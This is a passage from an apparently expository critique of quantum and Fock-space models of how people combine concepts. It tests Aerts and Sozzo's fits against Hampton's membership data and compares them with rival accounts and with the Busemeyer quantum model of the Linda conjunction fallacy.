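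Aerts also built an eight-dimensional version with real numbers. It reverses the roles of items and concepts, so that each item is a vector and each concept is a subspace. Its advantage is that a combination such as "instruments or tools" has the same representation for every item. In the complex model, the direction of the superposition depends on the phases that the modeller gives to |A⟩ and |B⟩. Aerts still expects the complex model to prove more fundamental, especially for combinations of many concepts.

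### A concept with its own meaning

Aerts interprets the superposition as a new concept, "A or B". Someone who thinks of "instruments or tools" in this way makes a single judgement about whether an eraser belongs with the kind of thing the whole phrase brings to mind, instead of checking whether it is an instrument and then whether it is a tool. On this reading, the interference term measures how much better or worse an item fits the new concept than it fits the two original concepts on average.

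Sunglasses are an example of a worse fit. Their weight is 0.4 as sportswear and 0.2 as sports equipment, but only 0.1 for "sportswear or sports equipment". Aerts and Sozzo say this is because the new category suits sunglasses less well than either original category. The almond is Aerts's example of a better fit. People are unsure whether it is a fruit or a vegetable, and this doubt makes it a fairly good member of "fruits or vegetables".

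The explanation of the almond is plausible, but the interference term cannot produce the almond's weight. The term is at most √(μ(A)μ(B)), which is never more than half the sum of the two weights, so it cannot raise the weight for the combination above that sum. The almond's weight for the disjunction does exceed the sum. The idea of a new concept therefore covers a case that the formula meant to express it cannot. The idea also does not depend on the formula, since Hampton had already suggested that the meaning of a category can shift when people hear it next to another.

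The formula also contains nothing specific to the word "or". The average lies between the two single weights, so it is too low for a logical "or" and too high for a logical "and". Hampton's participants most often departed from logic in the same directions, underextending disjunctions and overextending conjunctions. Aerts concluded that the two errors have the same cause, and used the same superposition for "fruits and vegetables" as for "fruits or vegetables".

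## Why was a Fock space added to the model?

In Hampton's conjunction data, a cave has a membership weight of 0.2821 as a building, 0.95 as a dwelling and 0.2821 as "building and dwelling". These weights are consistent with classical probability because they fit a population in which everyone who calls a cave a building also calls it a dwelling. But the interference model cannot reproduce them. The average of the two single weights is 0.616, and interference can move it by at most √(0.7179 × 0.05) = 0.189, so the model allows only conjunction weights from 0.427 to 0.806.

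Aerts learned how common such failures were only after building the interference model. Hampton's published tables listed the items that departed most from the fuzzy-set rules, so Aerts asked him for the data on the rest. The model failed on 64 items, and its largest errors were on items that people had judged logically. For example, gardening has a weight of 1 as a hobby, 0 as a game and 1 as "a hobby or a game", but the model gives 0.5 for the combination, as it does for the apple. Aerts considered whether some items are classical and others quantum, but chose to build one larger model that covers both.

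### Two ways of answering the same question

The larger model assumes that people can take the question "Is an apple a fruit or a vegetable?" in two ways. First, they can treat "fruits or vegetables" as one new concept and judge how well an apple fits it, which is the kind of judgement the interference model describes. An apple is a poor example of this mixed category because it is so plainly a fruit. Second, they can ask separately whether an apple is a fruit and whether it is a vegetable, then combine the answers by logic, so that one yes is enough.

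Aerts again borrows from the double-slit experiment. The new-concept judgement corresponds to one particle and two open slits. The separate judgements correspond to two identical particles, one sent through each slit. For "or", at least one of them must hit a given spot. Both miss with probability (1 − μ(A))(1 − μ(B)), so at least one hits with probability μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B). For the apple this is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, as observed. For "and", both must hit the spot, which has probability μ(A)μ(B). In the psychological version, a person judges two mental copies of the apple, one against each concept.

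Multiplying the two weights assumes that the two answers are independent, like two coin tosses. Logic does not require independence, and the assumption causes problems later.

### The space, the state and the projection

Physicists use a Fock space to describe systems in which the number of particles is not fixed. A full Fock space has room for any number of particles, but this model needs only one or two. It starts from the Hilbert space H of the interference model, which has three dimensions, and takes two steps:

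- The tensor product H ⊗ H holds the separate judgements. The vector |A⟩ ⊗ |B⟩ has nine coordinates, one for each product of a coordinate of |A⟩ and a coordinate of |B⟩. Its length is the product of their lengths, which is 1.
- The direct sum H ⊕ (H ⊗ H) writes the three coordinates of H and the nine of H ⊗ H in a single list of twelve. Any vector that uses only the first three is perpendicular to any vector that uses only the last nine.

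The state vector for a combined concept has a part in each space:

ψ = n × (|A⟩ + |B⟩)/√2 + m × |A⟩ ⊗ |B⟩, with m² + n² = 1.

Aerts also gives each part a phase of its own, but these phases have no effect on the result. The projection for "and" is M ⊕ (M ⊗ M). It applies M, the projection from the interference model, to the new concept, and it applies M ⊗ M to the two copies, which keeps only the part in which both copies are members. The membership weight is the squared length of the shadow of ψ:

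1. The two parts of the shadow are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add.
2. The new-concept part contributes n² times the weight from the interference model, which is the average of the single weights plus the interference term.
3. The shadow of |A⟩ has length √μ(A) and that of |B⟩ has length √μ(B). The shadow of m × |A⟩ ⊗ |B⟩ therefore has length m√μ(A)√μ(B), and it contributes m²μ(A)μ(B).

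This gives

μ(A and B) = m²μ(A)μ(B) + n²(½(μ(A) + μ(B)) + Re⟨A|M|B⟩).

For "or", only the part with two copies changes. The answer is now no only if both copies fail, so the projection on H ⊗ H is everything except (1 − M) ⊗ (1 − M). Its contribution is m² times 1 − (1 − μ(A))(1 − μ(B)), and the formula becomes

μ(A or B) = m²(μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B)) + n²(½(μ(A) + μ(B)) + Re⟨A|M|B⟩).

The phase angle, and with it the interference term, can differ between "and" and "or".

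For the cave, separate judgements give 0.2821 × 0.95 = 0.268, and the new concept without interference gives 0.616. The observed value of 0.2821 lies between these two. Setting m² = 0.9595 reproduces it, since 0.9595 × 0.268 + 0.0405 × 0.616 = 0.282.

The elderberry is an even simpler case. Everyone called it a fruit and nobody called it a vegetable, but its weight for "fruits or vegetables" was only 0.8. Interference must be zero when a single weight is 0 or 1, so the new concept gives exactly 0.5, while separate judgements give 1. The equation m² + 0.5n² = 0.8 then has one solution, m² = 0.6 and n² = 0.4. (*General Quantum Modeling of Combining Concepts* prints the observed weight as 0.55, but the 0.4 it gives for the new concept corresponds to 0.8.) Other items with single weights of 1 and 0 work in the same way:

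| Item and combined concept | Separate judgements | New concept without interference | Observed | m² | n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave, "building and dwelling" | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.282 | 0.9595 | 0.0405 |
| Apple, "fruits or vegetables" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goldfish, "pets or farmyard animals" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Raisin, "fruits or vegetables" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Elderberry, "fruits or vegetables" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

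### What do m² and n² measure?

In *Modeling Concept Combinations in a Quantum-theoretic Framework*, Aerts and Sozzo (2014) interpret m² as the share of logical thought in a judgement and n² as the share of "conceptual" or "emergent" thought, in which a new concept forms. They believe both processes run at once in each person, in superposition. Because overextension and underextension are so common, they conclude that emergent thought is dominant and logical thought secondary.

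The formulas work without a superposition of the two processes, because interference occurs between |A⟩ and |B⟩ inside the new-concept part, but not between that part and the separate judgements. The result would be the same if a share m² of people judged the two concepts separately and everyone else judged the new concept. For the elderberry, 60% of people could have reasoned logically while 40% gave it an even chance of belonging to the mixed category. Researchers cannot use membership weights to distinguish this ordinary mixture from a superposition.

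In most cases the data do not determine m² and n² either. A mantelpiece has a weight of 0.4 as a house furnishing, 0.8 as furniture and 0.75 for the disjunction. Aerts shows that the 2007 model can match the 0.75 exactly when the new concept's share is 0.07, 0.4 or 1, if the angles are chosen to suit each share. Aerts chooses 0.2865, because the model's average prediction over all possible angles then equals the observed weight. This choice is a convention, and nobody has measured how people think when they judge a mantelpiece. The data determine the elderberry's shares better, because there is no interference to adjust.

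Even when the data determine the share, it can mislead, because the model treats the separate answers as independent. Suppose half of people call an item both A and B, and the other half call it neither. If everyone is logical, the weight for "A and B" is 0.5. In the model, judging A and B separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while judging "A and B" as a new concept gives 0.5 without interference. The formula without interference would therefore set n² to 1 and classify a perfectly logical population's thought as entirely emergent. Likewise, the model assigns the cave 4% emergent thought because its observed weight is slightly above the product of the single weights, as it would be if the same people tended to accept it as a building and as a dwelling.

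The best argument for combining the two kinds of judgement comes from items that neither kind can fit alone. Aerts names 27 of them among the disjunctions. A wall mirror, for example, has a weight of 1 as furniture and 0.6 as a house furnishing. For the disjunction, separate judgements give a weight of 1, and the new concept in the 2007 model gives at most 0.887. The observed weight is 0.95. But only 20 people judged each disjunction, so a weight of 0.95 means that about one person said no. Occasional lapses of attention among people who judge logically would explain the mirror just as well, but they would be a weaker explanation of the elderberry, which about four people in 20 rejected.

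### Almonds and peanuts

The almond's single weights are 0.2 and 0.1, so separate judgements give 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28. The new concept gives at most 0.15 + √(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.291. The formula takes a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed 0.291 for any values of m², n² and the angle, and this is well below the observed 0.425.

Neither part of the "or" formula can exceed μ(A) + μ(B), so the formula fails for every item whose disjunction weight is above that sum. Hampton's list of large deviations has nine such items from "fruits or vegetables" alone. With groups this small, the result for almond could be an accident of sampling, but nine such results are harder to dismiss.

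The formula also cannot reproduce the weights of some items that fit classical probability. A peanut has weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the third must be the sum of the first two if nobody thinks a peanut is both a fruit and a vegetable. The model's separate judgements give 0.37 because they include some overlap, and the new concept reaches only 0.373. In *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, Aerts gives the model's figure for the peanut as 0.37 and says that a Fock space can "usually" model the items that interference cannot. Aerts and Sozzo say the formulas cover "almost all" of Hampton's data.

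The abstract of *General Quantum Modeling of Combining Concepts* goes further and reports a very accurate match with the complete results of Hampton's disjunction experiment. That paper does fit the almond, but with a different formula. It does not require |A⟩ and |B⟩ to be perpendicular, so their sum need not have length √2, and the model divides by whatever length the sum has. The new-concept part becomes

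(μ(A) + μ(B) + 2√(μ(A)μ(B)) cos α) / (2 + 2√(μ(A)μ(B)) cos α + 2√((1 − μ(A))(1 − μ(B))) cos β),

where α is the angle between the phases of the "member" parts and β the angle between those of the "not a member" parts. For the almond, Aerts uses only this part, with α = 0° and β = 122.48°. The "member" parts then reinforce each other and have a squared length of 0.583 together. The "not a member" parts largely cancel, which leaves 0.789. Dividing 0.583 by the total of 1.371 gives 0.425.

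This freedom makes the 2007 formula much harder to test than the later model, which requires |A⟩ and |B⟩ to be perpendicular. If 1% of people accept an item as A and 1% accept it as B, the 2007 formula can give it any weight from 0 to 1 as "A or B", while the later model can give it at most 0.02. The later model fails some tests, including the one with the almond.

Even with the extra freedom, the 2007 paper reports no exact match for 17 of the 192 items. Eleven of the misses are no larger than 0.054, which is roughly one person's answer. The other six are:

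| Item and combined concept | μ(A) | μ(B) | Observed μ(A or B) | Closest the 2007 model comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli, "fruits or vegetables" | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.724 |
| Coconut, "fruits or vegetables" | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.774 |
| Sugar, "spices or herbs" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Guide dog, "pets or farmyard animals" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.774 |
| Circus clowns, "sportswear or sports equipment" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
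| Suntan lotion, "sportswear or sports equipment" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The 2007 paper's treatment of separate judgements also gives the wrong result for broccoli. If nobody calls broccoli a fruit and 80% call it a vegetable, the disjunction should logically get 0.8, but the paper's formula for two identical particles gives 0.667. The later model gets 0.8 by using |A⟩ ⊗ |B⟩ alone, without adding |B⟩ ⊗ |A⟩ as physicists do for identical particles.

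The two formulas are easy to mix up. Aerts and Sozzo illustrate the later one with a donkey, which has a weight of 0.5 as a pet, 0.9 as a farmyard animal and 0.7 for the disjunction. Their values of m² = 0.26, n² = 0.74 and an angle of 77.34° match those in the 2007 paper. These values give 0.7 in the 2007 formula but 0.80 in the later one. The later formula would give 0.7 with the same shares and an angle of about 113°. It would also give 0.7 with no logical thought and no interference, because 0.7 is the average of the donkey's two single weights.

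Aerts's eight-dimensional model with real numbers offers another way to account for items like the almond. In that model, each concept is a subspace, and "A or B" is the smallest subspace that contains both. For example, if two lines cross at 20° on a sheet of paper, the smallest flat surface containing both is the sheet itself. If an arrow of length 1 lies on the sheet at 80° to each line, its shadow on either line has a squared length of only 0.03, but its shadow on the sheet has a squared length of 1. The weight for "or" can therefore be far above the sum of the single weights.

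This version weakens the usual explanation of the almond. Aerts places the tilted subspaces in the half of the model that represents separate judgements, and states that this is enough to explain deviations of the almond's type. Earlier in the same paper, though, Aerts uses the almond as an example of an item for which the new-concept judgement is "strongly dominant".

### "Tall and not tall"

Sozzo (2018), in *A Quantum Probability Explanation in Fock Space for Borderline Contradictions*, applies the formula for "and" to sentences such as "John is tall and John is not tall". Logically, this is false of everyone, but some people accept it about a man of middling height. The data come from an experiment that Alxatib and Pelletier published in 2011. Sozzo first shows that no single classical probability space can represent them, then substitutes "tall" and "not tall" for A and B and calculates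 the interference term and the two shares from the data. An extension covers "John is neither tall nor not tall".

Sozzo reports that the model agrees with the data and gives emergent thought the larger weight. On this account, people who accept the sentence are judging whether John fits a new concept, "tall and not tall". A man of medium height fits it fairly well, so they are not contradicting themselves.

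The agreement is weak evidence, because the formula could hardly have failed for the most doubtful cases. If half of people call John tall and half call him not tall, the average is 0.5 and interference can add or subtract up to 0.5, so the model allows every weight from 0 to 1. The supposedly logical part of the model also departs from logic here. For a single John, logic gives the contradiction "tall and not tall" a weight of 0, but this part of the model gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it uses two independent copies of John, and one can be tall while the other is not.

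Sozzo also compares this model with one that Blutner, Pothos and Bruza published in 2012. The two differ in structure and underlying ideas, but both use quantum effects to explain borderline contradictions. Even if that explanation is right, it does not favour a Fock space model over other quantum models.

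## Do these models explain the membership data or only fit them?

Each of Hampton's items has three membership weights. The Fock-space model takes the two single-concept weights as given and fits the third with two adjustable numbers, the interference angle and the share of logical thought. The disjunction experiment has 192 items, so the model has up to 384 adjustable numbers to fit 192 weights. A model with this much freedom can match most of the data whether or not it describes how people think.

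### How much a good fit is worth

The modeller calculates the angle from the observed weight, so a solution exists whenever that weight lies within the model's range. A single item can therefore contradict the model only if its weight falls outside that range, as the cuckoo's does. The cuckoo's weight as a bird is 1, which rules out interference. The model's weight for "bird and pet" must then lie between 0.575, the value from separate judgements, and 0.788, the value from the new concept, but the observed weight is 0.842.

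Without interference, the model gives a weighted mean of the product and the average of the two membership weights, which an ordinary mixture of people can also produce. For the cave, the fit corresponds to a crowd in which about 96% of people judge "building" and "dwelling" separately, 2% consider only whether a cave is a building, and 2% consider only whether it is a dwelling.

A model without quantum theory can also easily reproduce much of what interference does. Suppose the people who attend to only one category do not have to split evenly between the two. The pencil eraser's weight of 0.45 then follows if five in six of them think only of instruments and one in six only of tools. This model has one free number per item, as the interference model does with its angle, and it explains just as little. It can match any weight between the two single weights, so for conjunctions, the items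 that would favour interference are those whose weight for "A and B" is higher than both single weights.

Items whose conjunction weight exceeds both single weights are rare, and the excess is usually tiny. Hampton (1997), in *Conceptual Combination*, tested six pairs of categories and found no conjunction that exceeded both single weights by more than 0.025. Aerts and Sozzo emphasise mint, which has a weight of 0.87 as a food, 0.81 as a plant and 0.90 as "food and plant". The excess of 0.03 is about one person's answer in a group of 40. In *A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure*, Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015) single out the olive, the prize bull and the door bell from the Brussels group's own experiments as "classically highly problematical". Those experiments also had 40 raters, and the three conjunction weights exceed the higher single weight by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01.

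The fits described so far use new parameter values for every item. A fairer test would estimate the values from some items and use them to predict the rest. For instance, a modeller could estimate a single share of logical thought from 12 of the "fruits or vegetables" items and apply it to the other 12.

Hampton's 1997 analysis tested its equations more strictly. For each combination, such as "tools which are also weapons", it used one equation to predict the average ratings of all 20 items on the list from their ratings as "tools" and "weapons". These equations accounted for 93% of the variation on average. They were still fitted to existing data, but each used a few numbers for 20 items instead of two numbers for each item.

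In 1988, one category in each pair influenced the combined judgement more than the other, and in 1997, with new students and new lists, the same category was dominant in all six pairs. All 12 categories also had more influence after "which are also" than before it. The superposition of |A⟩ and |B⟩ gives both concepts equal weight and is the same in either order, so the Fock-space model predicts neither pattern. It can reproduce them only through the values the modeller picks for each item.

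### Hampton's commentary

Hampton (2014), who had supplied most of the data, commented in *Conceptual combination* on the Brussels group's use of them in *Concepts and Their Dynamics*. That paper depicts "fruits or vegetables" as light passing through two holes.

The first complaint is that the paper treats typicality and membership as one quantity. Hampton thinks similarity to a prototype drives both judgements, but in different ways. Typicality falls steadily as similarity falls, whereas people doubt membership only near the category's border. A bat, for example, somewhat resembles a bird but has a membership weight of zero in that category. The complaint is fair when applied to the paper's main illustration, which turns ratings that mix typicality with membership into probabilities of choosing an item. It applies less to the membership weights in the Fock-space model, which do not measure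 typicality.

Hampton's second complaint is about sampling error. Hampton thinks the paper sometimes treats the ratings like readings from a physical instrument, although the data "had just 10 participants per item mean". Hampton recommends ruling out measurement error first, and collecting data on more items from more people.

The figure of ten is right for the single categories in the disjunction experiment but not for the conjunctions. The cuckoo's weight of 0.575 is 23/40 and the cave's 0.2821 is 11/39, so about 40 people must have rated these items. Hampton's commentary cites "Hampton, 1988b" for the figure, which is the conjunction paper in its reference list. Aerts's group uses that label for the disjunction paper, so Hampton probably mixed up the two.

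Whether chance could explain the cuckoo's gap of 0.267 between "pet" and "bird and pet" depends on how many people supplied each weight. If a separate group of 40 people had supplied each one, the gap would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.10. The gap is almost three times that, and chance would rarely produce it. With groups of ten, the standard error would be about 0.19 and the gap would be unremarkable. In fact, the same people judged both categories, which usually makes a comparison more precise. But the cuckoo was chosen as an example from 96 items because its gap is large, and among that many items a large gap is more likely to arise by chance.

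The Fock-space model's closest value for the cuckoo misses by 0.054, which the same arithmetic puts well within the range of chance. It seems wrong to treat this miss as a failure or mint's extra 0.03 as a discovery, as we would have to if we required an exact fit for each item.

Sampling error cannot explain overextension as a whole. In his 1997 experiment, Hampton gave each list to separate groups of 20 students, 120 in all. The weights for conjunctions averaged 0.105 above the lower of the two single weights, which is the classical maximum. Sampling error inflates this difference, because the lower of two noisy figures tends to be too low. But with groups of 20 the bias is at most about 0.06, and it is that large only when both weights are close to one half. Hampton also analysed data that Storms and colleagues had collected on 50 conjunctions with 30 items each. Of these conjunctions,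 82% showed net overextension and 4% showed the reverse.

### Rival explanations

Hampton's commentary also objects to the Brussels group's claim that no traditional theory gives a satisfactory account of how concepts combine. Hampton had proposed one in the 1980s, the composite prototype model. It works on the attributes that people associate with a category instead of on the set of things in it:

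1. People merge the attributes of both categories into one list.
2. They adjust the list. An attribute that is necessary for either category stays necessary, one that is impossible for either stays impossible, and two incompatible attributes cannot both remain.
3. They accept an item if it is similar enough to the resulting composite.

For sharply defined categories this gives the logical answer. A bachelor Member of Parliament must have every defining attribute of a bachelor and every defining attribute of an MP. But most attributes of everyday categories are only usual, so a strong match on some can make up for a weak match on others, and the combination lets in items that one of the categories would exclude. Attributes can also drop out. Pets are affectionate and fish are not, while people eat fish but not their pets. A pet fish is neither affectionate nor eaten, so a guppy can match "pet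 fish" better than it matches "pet" or "fish". (When Storms and colleagues looked for items with this pattern of typicality, they found many, but the guppy was not one of them.)

This model predicts the direction of an error but not its size, and it is less developed for "or". Hampton suggests that fruits and vegetables together bring to mind all fresh produce, so people also include mushrooms, grains and nuts. This is a guess made after the fact, but it addresses the mushroom's weight of 0.9 for "fruits or vegetables", where the Fock-space formula allows at most 0.5.

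Another advantage of the composite prototype model is that researchers can measure its inputs without using the membership weights. In a second experiment in 1997, Hampton asked people to list the attributes of categories such as "vehicles which are not machines", and asked others how common each attribute was. The commentary calls on the Brussels group to similarly link its model's parameters to measurable attributes of the concepts. If people's lists of attributes could predict the interference angle for mint, the angle would begin to explain the membership data.

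Hampton otherwise agrees with much of the Brussels group's account, including its description of a concept as an entity whose state changes with its context. People in these experiments often say that they had never considered whether, for example, rhubarb is a fruit. Hampton treats the quantum model as a different level of analysis that could be combined with the composite prototype, and argues that the existing measurements are too rough to support any precise formula.

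Chater and colleagues have a simpler explanation, the compensation hypothesis, which says that people apply each condition more leniently when they have to satisfy more conditions at once. A director who needs a tall, handsome, blond actor with a Scottish accent and a good memory will settle for sandy hair and average height. To test this, they used combinations of three categories, and overextension increased, as they had predicted. The hypothesis does not explain which categories people will stretch. When students judged "a pet, a bird and a predator", they stretched "pet" 22 times, "predator" twice and "bird" never. Chater and colleagues think this depends on what people know about the situation. A Scottish audience would insist on the accent, but on a tour of Japan an Irish one might do. They regard their account as compatible with Hampton's.

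Janellen Huttenlocher and Larry Hedges proposed a statistical account in 1994. Hampton groups it with fuzzy logic because both calculate membership in a combination from degrees of membership in its parts. Hampton also cites it for the warning that measurement error can look like illogical judgement. Any account of this kind that keeps the meaning of each category fixed has difficulty explaining judgements about tree houses. In one of Hampton's groups, 80% of students called a tree house a building, but in another, every student accepted it as a "dwelling which is not a building".

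### What happens when people judge "not"?

Hampton's 1997 experiment was the first to study such negated combinations closely, and it found even more overextension in them, 0.143 on average. In follow-up work by the Brussels group, *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts* (2014) compared "A and B" with "A and not B", and *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought* (Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz, 2015) added "not A and B" and "not A and not B".

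The researchers tested their theory on 40 colleagues and friends, which is not an ideal sample. Each person judged 24 items for each of four pairs of categories: home furnishings and furniture, spices and herbs, pets and farmyard animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each pair had four rounds. In the first round for fruits and vegetables, people judged whether each item was a fruit, whether it was a vegetable and whether it belonged to "fruits and vegetables". The other rounds replaced one or both categories with their negations. Each person made 1,152 judgements in total, on Hampton's scale from −3 to +3. A rating of 0 counted as half a yes.

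Hampton avoided asking about a negated category by itself because he thought "not sports" covers an endless variety of things and means little. Aerts and colleagues agree that people treat "fruits" and "not fruits" differently, but they think it makes sense to ask about "not fruits" by itself. In the new-concept part of their model, "not fruits" is a concept with its own state vector, while in the logical part it means not being a fruit.

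Take the goldfish. Its weights were 0.93 for "pets", 0.17 for "farmyard animals", 0.12 for "not pets" and 0.81 for "not farmyard animals". The combinations came out as follows:

| Combination | Observed weight | Average of the two single weights | Lower of the two single weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and farmyard animals | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Pets and not farmyard animals | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
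| Not pets and farmyard animals | 0.17 | 0.145 | 0.12 |
| Not pets and not farmyard animals | 0.43 | 0.465 | 0.12 |

Under classical probability, no weight can exceed the value in the last column. The four observed weights must also add up to 1, because every item falls into exactly one of the four combinations, but they add up to 1.94.

Aerts and Sozzo fit these four weights with 16 numbers: four angles, four sizes for the interference, four shares of logical thought and four logical weights. The logical weights must be consistent with the single weights for "pets" and "farmyard animals", so only one of them is free. Each angle matters only in combination with the size of its interference term, so each pair counts as one number. By this count, the model still has nine free numbers for four observations. The plain average has none, and its largest error is 0.12.

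### The nearly constant deviation

Aerts and colleagues noticed that the departures from classical probability were much the same for all 96 items. They worked with five quantities, each of which should be zero if the weights are classical:

| Quantity | Observed mean | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| μ(A) − μ(A and B) − μ(A and not B) | −0.42 | −0.5 |
| μ(B) − μ(A and B) − μ(not A and B) | −0.43 | −0.5 |
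| μ(not A) − μ(not A and B) − μ(not A and not B) | −0.35 | −0.5 |
| μ(not B) − μ(A and not B) − μ(not A and not B) | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| 1 − the sum of all four combinations | −0.81 | −1 |

They concluded that they had found a deep mechanism by which the mind forms concepts, independent of what the concepts mean. The deviations are real, since they passed a strict statistical test for every item. But there is a much more ordinary reason to expect the deviations to be similar.

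If people average the weights of the two concepts, the weight for "A and B" is half of μ(A) plus half of μ(B), and the weight for "A and not B" is half of μ(A) plus half of μ(not B). Their sum is μ(A) plus half of (μ(B) + μ(not B)). If a concept's weight and its negation's weight add up to 1, this sum is μ(A) + 0.5, so the first quantity in the table is −0.5 for every item and every pair of concepts. The next three are also −0.5 by the same argument. The weights for all four combinations add up to μ(A) + μ(not A) + μ(B) + μ(not B), which is 2, so the last quantity is −1.

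Aerts and colleagues derive the same values, −0.5 and −1, from their superposition by assuming that the interference terms cancel out over the items. But only interference distinguishes the new-concept part of the model from an average. Once it cancels, the predicted values are not specific to quantum theory, because any averaging process would produce them.

The observed means are closer to zero than averaging predicts. Aerts and colleagues take this as a sign that logical thought is also present, though secondary. A mixture of people who average and people who follow logic would also fit. The five means imply that the weights of a concept and its negation add up to about 1.04 or 1.05, so pure averaging would give −1.09 for the last quantity. The observed −0.81 would then correspond to about three quarters averaging and one quarter logic.

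The deviation is also less constant than Aerts and colleagues suggest. The last quantity runs from −0.46 for a field mouse to −1.13 for a sculpture, and its mean is −0.71 for pets and farmyard animals but −0.92 for home furnishings and furniture. To show that the values were constant, they sorted them from smallest to largest and fitted a straight line, which accounted for 92% to 98% of the variation. Sorting puts the values in rising order, and a straight line usually fits such a sequence well, so the high percentages are not evidence that the values are constant.

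Hampton's 1997 data are a useful check because they include membership weights for both "A which are B" and "A which are not B" for the same items. Under plain averaging, the two weights must add up to between 0.5 and 1.5, but the actual sums ranged from 0.053 to 1.725. After Hampton controlled for the weight of A, the sum also tended to be larger for items near the border of B, though the correlation was modest (0.30). The composite prototype model predicts this pattern because a doubtful item can resemble both "B" and "not B", whereas a deviation that is the same for every item would not produce it.

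### What the Brussels group says about averaging and logic

The Brussels group does not deny that people's answers stay close to the average. Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2014), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition and the Foundations of Human Reasoning*, say that people sometimes hardly notice whether the word is "and" or "or", and judge how well the item fits the combination as a new concept. They cite the olive, which scored higher on the combination than on either single category, whichever word was used. Its weights still differed, at 0.65 for "fruits and vegetables" and 0.8 for "fruits or vegetables". The difference may come from the wording or from the two experiments having different participants.

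The negation experiments also led Aerts and colleagues to repair the logical half of the model. The original version treated the answers to "Is it A?" and "Is it B?" as independent. The new one replaces |A⟩ ⊗ |B⟩ with an entangled state, a vector in the same space that need not be a product of two separate vectors, so the two answers can depend on each other. They prove that this half can now reproduce every set of weights that classical probability allows. This improvement changes what the earlier fits meant. The old version needed 4% emergent thought to account for the cave's weights, but those weights are classical, so the new version can account for them with logical thought alone.

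Psychologists had long proposed two kinds of reasoning, one quick and associative and the other governed by rules. Aerts and colleagues say their theory differs because its mathematics fixes how the two are related, and because the two are superposed in each person instead of running separately. The membership weights cannot support the claim of superposition, because the revised formula still has no interference between the logical part and the new-concept part.

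## How do quantum models account for the conjunction fallacy?

The best-known quantum model of probability judgement is simpler than the Fock-space model. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, use it to explain why people rate "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The model treats whether Linda is a feminist and whether she is a bank teller as incompatible questions, so a judge has to consider them one at a time. The judge starts with the one that seems more likely to be true, which for Linda is that she is a feminist. The probability of the conjunction is the squared length of the state vector after projecting it first onto "feminist" and then onto "bank teller".

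The argument for treating the questions as incompatible is that it requires fewer dimensions. Suppose a judge thinks about feminism together with age (young or old) and sexual orientation (gay or straight), which makes eight combinations, and about jobs in terms of four professions and two salary levels, which also makes eight. Representing every combination of the two sets would take 64 dimensions. A judge who has rarely thought about feminism and jobs together can represent them in eight, using one set of perpendicular directions for feminism and a rotated set for jobs. However, the judge cannot use both sets of directions at once.

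Busemeyer and colleagues give several reasons for the likelier-first rule. The likelier statement fits the story better, so it may come to mind sooner, and people tend to look first for what they expect to confirm. The rule has an exception when one event causes the other. When asked about a rise in cigarette tax and a fall in teenage smoking, people presumably think about the tax first. The rule assumes that people can tell which statement is likelier before estimating how likely the pair is, but a rough ranking is enough.

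### Linda in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the "feminist" line lie 21.8° from the state vector, and the "bank teller" line a further 49.7° away in the same direction, or 71.5° from the state vector. (The angles are rounded.) When a vector of length 1 meets a line at an angle θ, its projection has length cos θ. This gives:

- "Feminist" has probability cos² 21.8° = 0.862.
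- Once the judge has settled on "feminist", "bank teller" has probability cos² 49.7° = 0.418.
- "Feminist and bank teller" therefore has probability 0.862 × 0.418 = 0.36.
- "Bank teller" on its own has probability cos² 71.5° = 0.10.

The conjunction comes out more than three times as probable as "bank teller" alone. This result depends on the order in which the judge considers the two descriptions. If the judge considered bank telling first, the conjunction would have a probability of 0.10 × 0.418 ≈ 0.04, and there would be no fallacy.

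On this account, the description of Linda makes it hard to imagine her working in a bank. Once the judge has concluded that she is a feminist, the judge disregards many of the details about her and can more easily imagine a feminist working as a bank teller. Busemeyer and colleagues present this as a precise version of two of Tversky and Kahneman's ideas. The length of a projection measures how well Linda resembles a type of person, and the first answer makes thoughts relevant to the second question more available.

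### What is the interference term?

The state vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one along "feminist" and one along "not feminist". Projecting each part onto the "bank teller" line gives two shorter vectors, with lengths of about 0.600 and 0.283. They point in opposite directions, so their sum has a length of only 0.317, and squaring this gives the 0.10 for "bank teller". Squaring first and adding afterwards would give a much larger number. The interference term makes up the difference:

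| Contribution to "bank teller" | Probability |
|---|---|
| Path through "feminist" | 0.360 |
| Path through "not feminist" | 0.080 |
| Interference term | −0.340 |
| Total | 0.100 |

The first row is also the probability of the conjunction, so the model produces the fallacy whenever the interference term is negative and larger in magnitude than the probability of the path through "not feminist".

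The interference term is meant to capture a conflict between two lines of thought. The features that suggest a feminist bank teller differ from those that suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. A judge who is asked only about bank telling has not settled the question of feminism, so both sets of features influence the judgement and partly cancel. If the judge has already answered "feminist", only the first set influences the judgement, so there is no cancellation.

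In models of combined concepts, the interference term raises or lowers the weight of the combination relative to the average of two membership weights. In the Linda model, it instead changes the probability of "bank teller" relative to the sum of the two paths, 0.44, which is the value the law of total probability requires. It does not affect the probability of the conjunction, so on this account people commit the fallacy because they rate "bank teller" too low, not because they rate the conjunction too high.

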